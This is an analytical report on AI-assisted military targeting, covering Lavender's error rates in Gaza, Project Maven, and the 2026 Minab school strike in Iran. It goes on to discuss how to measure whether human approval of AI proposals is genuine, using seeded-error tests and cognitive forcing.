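If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Because the 10% comes from a sample, the true number could be higher or lower. A sample of 300 names, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2,400 to 5,000.

The threshold matters more because lowering it normally raises the share of wrong names, as it did in the invented district. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence staff. Unless intelligence staff drew a new sample after each change, the 90% figure may not apply to the list of 37,000.

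It is also unclear what counted as a correct identification. Abraham describes the 90% in one passage as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another as the share who belonged to its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as a correct identification only under the first definition.

### Marked, approved and attacked

Lavender marked 37,000 people, and the officers gave no total for how many of them were approved as targets or attacked. B. said "we took out thousands of people". Another officer, C., spoke of always having "another 36,000 waiting". If C. meant the number literally, this suggests that most of the people on the list had not been attacked.

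Official totals cover all kinds of targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that by 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza. The total does not show how many were people on Lavender's list and how many buildings that Gospel had proposed.

Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) reports classified data in which Israeli military intelligence had identified 8,900 fighters by name among the dead by May 2025. That is about a quarter of 37,000, but the count includes fighters killed in any way, such as in ground combat, and some may not have been on Lavender's list. It may also omit civilians whom Lavender wrongly marked.

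The officers also disagreed about how long forces attacked junior militants at home. One, E., said these mass bombings lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another source said everyone marked by Lavender went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of these strikes came before or soon after the general permission, and the 20-second check applied to far fewer deaths than readers might infer from the figure of 37,000.

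### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations. It said this was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

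The military said in the statement that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own additional restrictions. It said that each target must also be assessed for expected military advantage and harm to civilians, and that forces do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It also said that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, that most of the military's own munitions were precision-guided, and that it had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

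The military's account of its directives and the officers' accounts of their work could both be true, because officers may not carry out an examination that a directive requires. RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. Some units may have examined names properly while others checked only that the voice was a man's.

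The two accounts clearly conflict on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University gives the officers' account some official support. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to accept that the military had no such predictive tool. It also supports the military's account that human approval is required in principle, but it was given before the war and so cannot show how officers worked during it.

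*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether analysts examined targets again after the software first assessed them. System logs could answer this by showing how long officers kept each file open, what evidence they consulted and why they rejected names. If analysts properly examined all 37,000 names and 10% were wrong, the logs should show roughly 3,700 rejections, mostly for reasons other than sex. Few rejections of men would support the officers' account. Investigators would also need the order giving general permission, the original sample, the history of the threshold and a record linking names to strikes.

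None of these records is public. Three officers told The New York Times that their units relied on Lavender's listing alone. Their accounts corroborate Abraham's reporting through another news organisation, though some of them may also be among his anonymous sources.

### Later reporting and research

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The finding concerns the quality of the proposals more than the time officers spent reviewing them.

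Academic work in 2026 has mostly analysed existing evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that Lavender lets operators defer to it, which limits their opportunity to challenge its results. It cites earlier work for this and for the 10% error rate, so repeated citation of the two figures does not make them more certain. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has played down the technology by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis, which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

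*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary released in September 2026 and named after the Israeli military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. Having more sources than the 2024 report strengthens the evidence, but the film does not test that report independently, because Abraham also wrote the report and some of the testimony had already appeared in earlier articles. According to Screen Daily, the film gives 15% as an acceptable error rate. On a list of 37,000 names, that would mean 5,550 were wrong, though the 15% may not refer to the same list or check.

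The Israeli army rejected the testimonies (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026), Zlochin questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The question is reasonable, since an officer working at one stage of a long process may not see the checks that colleagues make earlier or later. It is a weaker objection to B.'s account of the 20 seconds, because B. was describing their own work.

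### Empty approval or permissive policy

In the film's account, officers approved the strikes knowing that families were at home. Abraham does not consider mistakes the main issue. An approval can be nominal on one question and deliberate on another, as when an officer does not know whether the man is a fighter but knows that ten other people are in the house.

One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose forces attack 100 such houses, but 10 of the supposed operatives are actually civilians. The strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect identity check would stop 10 strikes and save 110 civilians, or about 11%. If officers instead replaced the 10 wrong names with correct ones from the list, the check would save a net 10 civilians. The other deaths would result from human leaders' decisions to attack low-ranking fighters at home and to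 accept that many civilian deaths.

Ben Daniel argues that AI was still essential because Israel's leaders wanted more destruction than the army's existing procedures could support, and cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

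The pace of the bombing only partly supports this argument. The first 1,500 targets work out to 750 a day over two days, while the army's total of 15,000 by 10 November implies about 410 a day over the next 33 days. So the fastest bombing came before the general permission to use Lavender. Gospel may have supplied some of those first targets, and Israel had run out of targets in earlier wars. Software more plausibly explains how the army kept finding targets for weeks than how it started so fast. Netanyahu's reported answer also suggests that a shortage of approved targets might not have stopped the bombing.

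If the officers' testimony is accurate, the person who checked for a man's voice had formal authority over each name but almost no real say in who was on the list. People still decided how much influence Lavender had, since commanders had told officers to treat its results much like an order, and people chose the threshold. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, similarly says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that people decide how the military uses these systems.

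Some of those people were fairly junior. One source told Abraham they had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," the source said.

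## Maven in use: early strikes, the 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school

Outsiders know more about Maven's interface than about how officers use it in war. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, beginning with drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that officers use to find targets and plan strikes.

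### From a yellow box to a strike order

Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS, relying mostly on public demonstrations, describes how an operator gets from a detection to a strike.

| Step | What the operator sees | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
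| Detection | A yellow box around an object in live drone or satellite video | Checks the software's label |
| Target | The object on the map, with other intelligence about the area | Selects it |
| Weapon | A ranked list of aircraft or other weapons within reach | Compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one |
| Order | The chosen target and weapon together | Orders the strike |
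| Result | Video of the place after the attack | Judges the effect |

According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, this used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections from one to another by hand. The transfers were slow and invited copying errors, but each one also put the target in front of someone who might have questioned it.

In the first two steps, the operator judges what the object is. Time, distance and fuel help the operator choose a weapon, but not determine whether the target is the right one. CSIS's account of the demonstrations does not mention a legal check or a civilian-harm estimate. American procedures call for both, so real strikes presumably involve more than these clicks.

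The first step also applies only to objects that the software finds. A naval base that analysts listed years ago is already labelled, and the operator relies on a database to identify it. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones that have already been identified.

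### Somalia and Barisha

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars records to examine what happened to civilians afterwards. She simply compared alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Airwars published the research with The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

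| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The rest reflects deadlier strikes, but the evidence for that is weak. The last row of the table compares about 9 strikes with a little over 30, few enough that chance could explain the difference.

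The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules applied for roughly the last nine months of the "before" period, so comparing the two periods does not separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven.

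A better analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about its role without a large enough sample. The figures show no sign of a fall in harm, which counts against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but deaths might have risen even more without it.

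Early Maven models were poor. Katrina Manson's book on the project puts their detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. They are also weak evidence of how accurate the software was in 2026.

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press when helicopters attacked. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use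 of his left hand. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a detection cannot show whether the people inside were farm workers or fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi. The published accounts do not include what else the commander knew or how much time there was to find out who they were. Without Maven, if the observers had missed the vehicle, the commander might never have had to decide about it.

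### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 28 March the total had passed 11,000, according to official figures, an average of about 380 a day and less than half the first day's total.

The 1,000 targets attacked on the first day average one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because reviewers work in parallel. Fifty reviewers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. Many were also deliberate targets that analysts had prepared in advance, in some cases years earlier. The total doesn't show how much human attention each target received, which may have ranged from hardly any to days.

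Accounts differ on how many of these targets AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 on the first day. A New York Times article, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same work if "suggesting" a target meant picking it from a list that people had already drawn up.

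### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that had once belonged to a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. A fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by the Times also show that watchtowers near the building had been removed and that it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

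An American intelligence analyst noticed these changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

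This went beyond uncertainty absorption, because the correct conclusion stayed in one tool and was never passed up, while the outdated one was passed on as fact. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, sent Central Command data that labelled the building as military, and officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates. When the agency's data is old, officers are expected to check it against newer imagery. In March 2026, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

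The no-strike list should have protected the school separately. But Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut Bryant's office, stopping its work on updating the list, according to the AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

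Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and ProPublica reports that "a handful" of the posts were later refilled for the Iran campaign. Defense One counted 16 such staff before the cuts, but that figure may include other posts. According to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), these teams help compile no-strike lists and advise on where civilians are concentrated. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

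The cuts did not cause the error, though a full team might have caught it. The analyst's note had already gone unused for years, including after Congress had the Pentagon set up a civilian protection office in late 2022. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill.

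The last chance to catch the error came in the days before the war, when there was little time. In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The fullest retelling is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than the findings it describes. The order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February. Using Maven, staff did work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school.

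It is unclear whether other checks took place. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab, or whether Central Command used the optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

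### The strike and the number of dead

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. The attack on the school came at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's investigation found that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The AP could not confirm how many weapons struck the school itself, but its analysis of satellite images shows hits on at least five buildings in the compound.

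Published death tolls range from at least 156 to 182. The lower figure comes from a UN fact-finding mission, as reported in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media figures in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, imply the higher one.

| Origin of the count | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
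| UN mission | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name, of whom 123 were children |
| Iranian state media, according to the AP | 168 | Total toll |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Mostly children |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

The number 168 appears as the total in one report and as the number of children in another, which may partly explain why the counts differ. The Airwars count is the best documented because its researchers spent months identifying individual victims from public sources. They also counted between 95 and 111 injured.

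### Old data, software or haste

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human one. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who collect intelligence and build target lists. They argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

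American forces have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair answer to the charge that Maven misidentified a school as a base, because the old label came from the military's own database and no published account attributes it to AI.

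Palantir's claim that Maven was not meant to catch outdated intelligence is a weaker answer to the charge that people relied on Maven too much. If the claim is right and some staff expected Maven to catch it, they were counting on a check that did not exist. The evidence that staff expected this is still thin. It comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and they do not say whether those staff worked on the strike that hit the school.

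CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. They told Cohen that databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. If they are right, the commanders had already been warned about stale data without needing an alert from Maven, and their decision looks more like deliberate acceptance of risk than automation bias.

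A commander can accept a general risk of that kind without deciding anything about a school. Suppose 200 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about their age, and 5 of those 200 are no longer military. A commander who sets aside all 200 warnings knows that some of the targets may be wrong, but nothing distinguishes the school from the other 199. Reviewing each of the 200 for half an hour would take 100 staff hours, or ten hours for ten people. That was probably feasible even in the last days of February, although it would have meant delaying some strikes or leaving other work undone.

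CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true, because they concern different people. Junior staff may have trusted the software while their superiors put speed first. Neither account supports the idea that Maven chose the school by itself.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary, but this account covers the commanders' formal authority and not what they knew. According to an American official who spoke to the AP, the people who developed the target did not know that the building was a school. Whoever approved the strike probably believed the target was a naval facility, which had not been there for about ten years.

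### The unpublished investigation

According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its report on the strike by 24 September 2026. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. Central Command then kept them, and an official told CNN that the command needed to look further into failures that went back years.

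The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but Cohen reports that the Pentagon had not requested this review by early July. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of CNN's sources said both could have run at the same time. The review would not have assigned blame, but it might have clarified what information was available before the strike.

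After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. By contrast, about four months after the Minab school strike, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that in June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation report. In July, about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account.

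The UN mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). It also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people. The mission concluded that the Americans had aimed a Tomahawk at the school, which is consistent with the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the school building itself had been labeled as military. The missile apparently hit its intended target, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped.

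### More checking by software

Central Command has since changed its procedures, in large part by adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

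These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. Software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and business listings, which no team of ten could do in a few days. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school, a person has to get the entry changed. Otherwise, the flag may have no more effect than the analyst's 2019 note.

The new checks may also lead staff to do less checking themselves. Suppose a target list contains 20 outdated labels, and staff working without the new checks find 10 and miss 10. If staff stop looking and rely on the software, 4 labels get through if it finds 16, but 12 get through if it finds only 8. The published accounts of the changes give no figure for how many outdated labels Maven now catches.

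Its success will probably vary with the kind of target. The Minab school should be among the easier cases because it had painted walls, a sports field and a business listing. A family that recently moved into a disused barracks should be a harder case because there would be no such signs.

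## How to tell whether approval is real, and what improves it

Central Command could easily count how many of Maven's proposals its officers approve, but the count would be a poor measure of how well they review them. A 99% approval rate could come from a planner that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches every mistake. It could also come from a planner that is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer who rejects one proposal in a hundred at random, which on average lets through 198 flawed plans in every 1,000.

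### A court that approves almost everything

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may monitor suspected spies and other foreign agents. Critics have called it a rubber stamp because it approves more than 99% of applications. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) counts the court's 2025 decisions in two ways.

| Outcome | Final applications | Proposed applications |
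|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 242 (97%) | 157 (61%) |
| Approved with changes | 8 (3%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | None reported | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

The totals differ partly because the first column covers only requests that include electronic surveillance, while the second also covers requests for physical searches alone. Most of the difference in outcomes comes from what happens before the government files a final application. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to the Senate. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then indicates whether to expect approval, and the government can add information,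 ask for less or drop the request.

Over three months in 2013, the FISA court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Walton cautioned that whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a "judgment call." James Boasberg, who also served on the court, later put the share at about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

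These figures are good evidence that someone reads the applications and can force changes, but weaker evidence that the court catches the bad ones. The court relies heavily on facts supplied by the government, so a judge may never learn what the government left out. Walton also pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps from 2008 to 2012, an even lower refusal rate. Both processes may filter out weak requests early, or judges may defer in both.

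A target list may likewise change a great deal before it reaches the commander. A headquarters that keeps only the final version could not prove these changes.

### An insurer's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx to review claims for certain common tests and treatments. Software checks the procedure and the patient's diagnosis against a list and flags claims that do not match. A company doctor then signs the denial. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

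Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple matching software, not AI. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some other claims proceed. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides were still taking testimony in August 2026 and had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action.

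The doctors' speed matters less than what they could have noticed. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed twice over a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer who read his records found the test justified. If the former employees are right, the doctors would not have learned this by spending more time on the same screen.

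The main human decisions came earlier, when managers chose what to put on the list. In 2014 they added a test for nerve damage after estimating that this would result in more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. This resembles category-level pre-approval, except that each denial letter carried the signature of a doctor who may not have made any decision about the claim.

A low number of appeals would not have shown that the health insurer Cigna was right to deny claims, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A commander may hear of even fewer errors, because the people best placed to report a mistaken strike may be dead.

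### Better measures

A high approval rate is still a reason to look further. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A reviewer who agrees often because the system is good would not be flagged if they could show that they had assessed its output.

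Several measures could help tell such a reviewer from an absent one.

| Measure | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rates for flawed and sound proposals, kept separate | Proposals whose quality someone knows, from planted flaws or later investigation | Known flaws may be easier to spot than unknown ones |
| Review time by difficulty | Time stamps, and difficulty ratings from people who did not review the proposals | An officer may leave a file open without reading it |
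| Whether the officer opened the evidence | Software logs | Officers may click on files without reading them |
| Changes made before approval | Every draft, with a reason for each change | The changes may be trivial |
| Agreement with a plan made without the AI | A second staff working separately on a sample of problems | Competent staffs also disagree with one another |

Rejection rates come closest to showing whether the officer would have rejected a flawed proposal. To learn how many sound proposals the officer rejected, investigators have to examine a random sample of rejected proposals as well as approved ones.

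Average review time doesn't show whether an officer spends longer on harder proposals. Suppose 80% of proposals are easy and the rest are hard. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each easy proposal and 140 seconds on each hard one averages 40 seconds, the same as an officer who spends 40 seconds on every proposal.

Review time can also become a target. PNHP, an American doctors' group, republished reporting that Cigna gave its doctors dashboards with a four-minute handling time for requests to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes. A headquarters that measures review time to make sure reviewers get enough of it could easily end up with a similar target.

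Planning without the AI takes more work than the other measures, but it can reveal omissions that they miss. Suppose a staff that has not seen the AI's recommendations chooses the same plan as the AI on 11 of 20 problems, and an equally good staff that has seen them does so on 19. The recommendations probably changed about eight decisions. Experts who do not know which staff chose which plan could then judge whether the changes were improvements. If most were, the second staff was relying on the AI sensibly.

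Each measure should also cover approvals and rejections separately. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs the score, profile and answers before accepting one candidate, but rejects another with a click because of a low machine score. An officer might similarly examine every proposal to strike a building but none of the proposals to leave one alone.

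### A seeded-error test

A seeded error is a known flaw that testers place in a proposal to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose testers take 20 sound target nominations and spoil each one, perhaps by attaching an image of a different building or deleting a report that families live there. They mix these into an officer's normal work, and the officer rejects 6.

The officer's estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%, so the officer may catch anywhere from one flaw in eight to slightly more than half. Even an officer with a perfect score could still miss about one flaw in six.

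The testers also need to know how often the officer rejects sound proposals, because an officer who rejects 30% of flawed proposals and 30% of sound ones has shown no skill at telling them apart.

Testers need more planted flaws to distinguish between reviewers whose catch rates are closer together. The table assumes that a good reviewer catches 80% of flaws, and that testers accept at most a 5% chance of failing a good reviewer or passing a poor one.

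| Share of flaws a poor reviewer catches | Planted flaws needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10 |
| 50% | About 30 |
| 60% | About 60 |
| 70% | About 200 |

A test of ten planted flaws with a pass mark of six is enough to detect a very poor reviewer. But if 1% of the proposals an officer reviews contain a planted flaw, a test of 60 flaws requires 6,000 proposals. At 100 proposals a day, that takes two months, and both the software and the officer may change in that time. Pooling ten officers' results would shorten this to six days, but it would measure the headquarters as a whole without identifying its weakest reviewers.

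Professionals can work for years without recognising most of the tests hidden in their work. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory in Texas, sends test materials through its normal workflow so that analysts do not know whether a case is real. Analysts recognised 51 of the 901 tests completed between 2015 and 2018. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that the laboratory first needed case managers to act as intermediaries between its analysts and the people requesting analyses.

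That separation is hard to copy in a headquarters, where a good officer is supposed to call the analyst about a doubtful report, so the officers who check properly are the most likely to uncover the test. The analyst would have to know about the test and give a convincing answer.

Live tests of targeting are also dangerous, because forces could attack a planted target if an officer approves it. Testers would need a reliable way to stop every planted proposal before orders go out, and someone independent would have to confirm that it works. Afterwards, testers would have to remove the false entries from every database, since the Minab case shows how long a wrong entry can last. The tests also take up review time that real proposals need.

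Commanders would also have to limit who knows about the tests, because a list of planted flaws shows which errors headquarters staff worry about, and an enemy could use it to design decoys. That secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice that a test is unsafe or badly designed.

Replaying old proposals in an exercise avoids most of these dangers, but officers then know someone is testing them. Raji and Liu (2025) warn in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of an experiment can bias people's decisions and so alter the measured effect. An officer who expects a quarter of the proposals to be flawed will look harder than usual. Exercises are therefore better for comparing officers or procedures than for estimating how many errors get through in war. A few carefully blocked live tests, preferably in quiet periods, could check that estimate.

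### Making reviewers think first

"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they can accept a machine's advice. One version requires people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three forcing designs reduced over-reliance on AI compared with two simple kinds of explanation, though people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

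*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises less encouraging results. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Across five other studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This may be why a map with a highlighted building helps an approver, while ten pages justifying a forecast of the enemy's movements may not.

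Another approach is to withhold part of the answer. In two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts, and partial explanations made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

For a target, recording a judgement first might mean writing down what the building appears to be before seeing the software's label, which takes perhaps half a minute. For a course of action, the staff would have to outline its own plan, which could take hours. A commander could require this for one problem in ten, chosen at random, and use the results to measure how much the AI changes decisions. The exercise loses its purpose if officers learn to type "unclear" to unlock the recommendation, so someone should check how often their first judgements are blank or vague.

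Talbert proposes a weaker version in which the officer sees the recommendation immediately but sees the software's confidence score only after recording a judgement. This prevents a high score from influencing that judgement, but the recommendation can still influence it.

Talbert would also require a one-sentence reason for each strike and pause approval if the officer cannot give one. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reasons would take about five and a half hours. Officers under pressure may soon paste in the same sentence or let the software write it. Another officer could check for this by trying to match a week's reasons to their targets. If a reason fits every target equally well, it could have been written without examining the target.

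There is little evidence that reflection of this kind improves accuracy. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a standard case with or without a debiasing exercise. The physicians who used the exercise believed it worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to plan review. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

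People who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed outputs than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate reviews. Open-minded people also did worse in that model, so the codes for right and wrong answers may be reversed. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is not a good reason to put assumption questions in a targeting system. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a procedure by whether officers like it.

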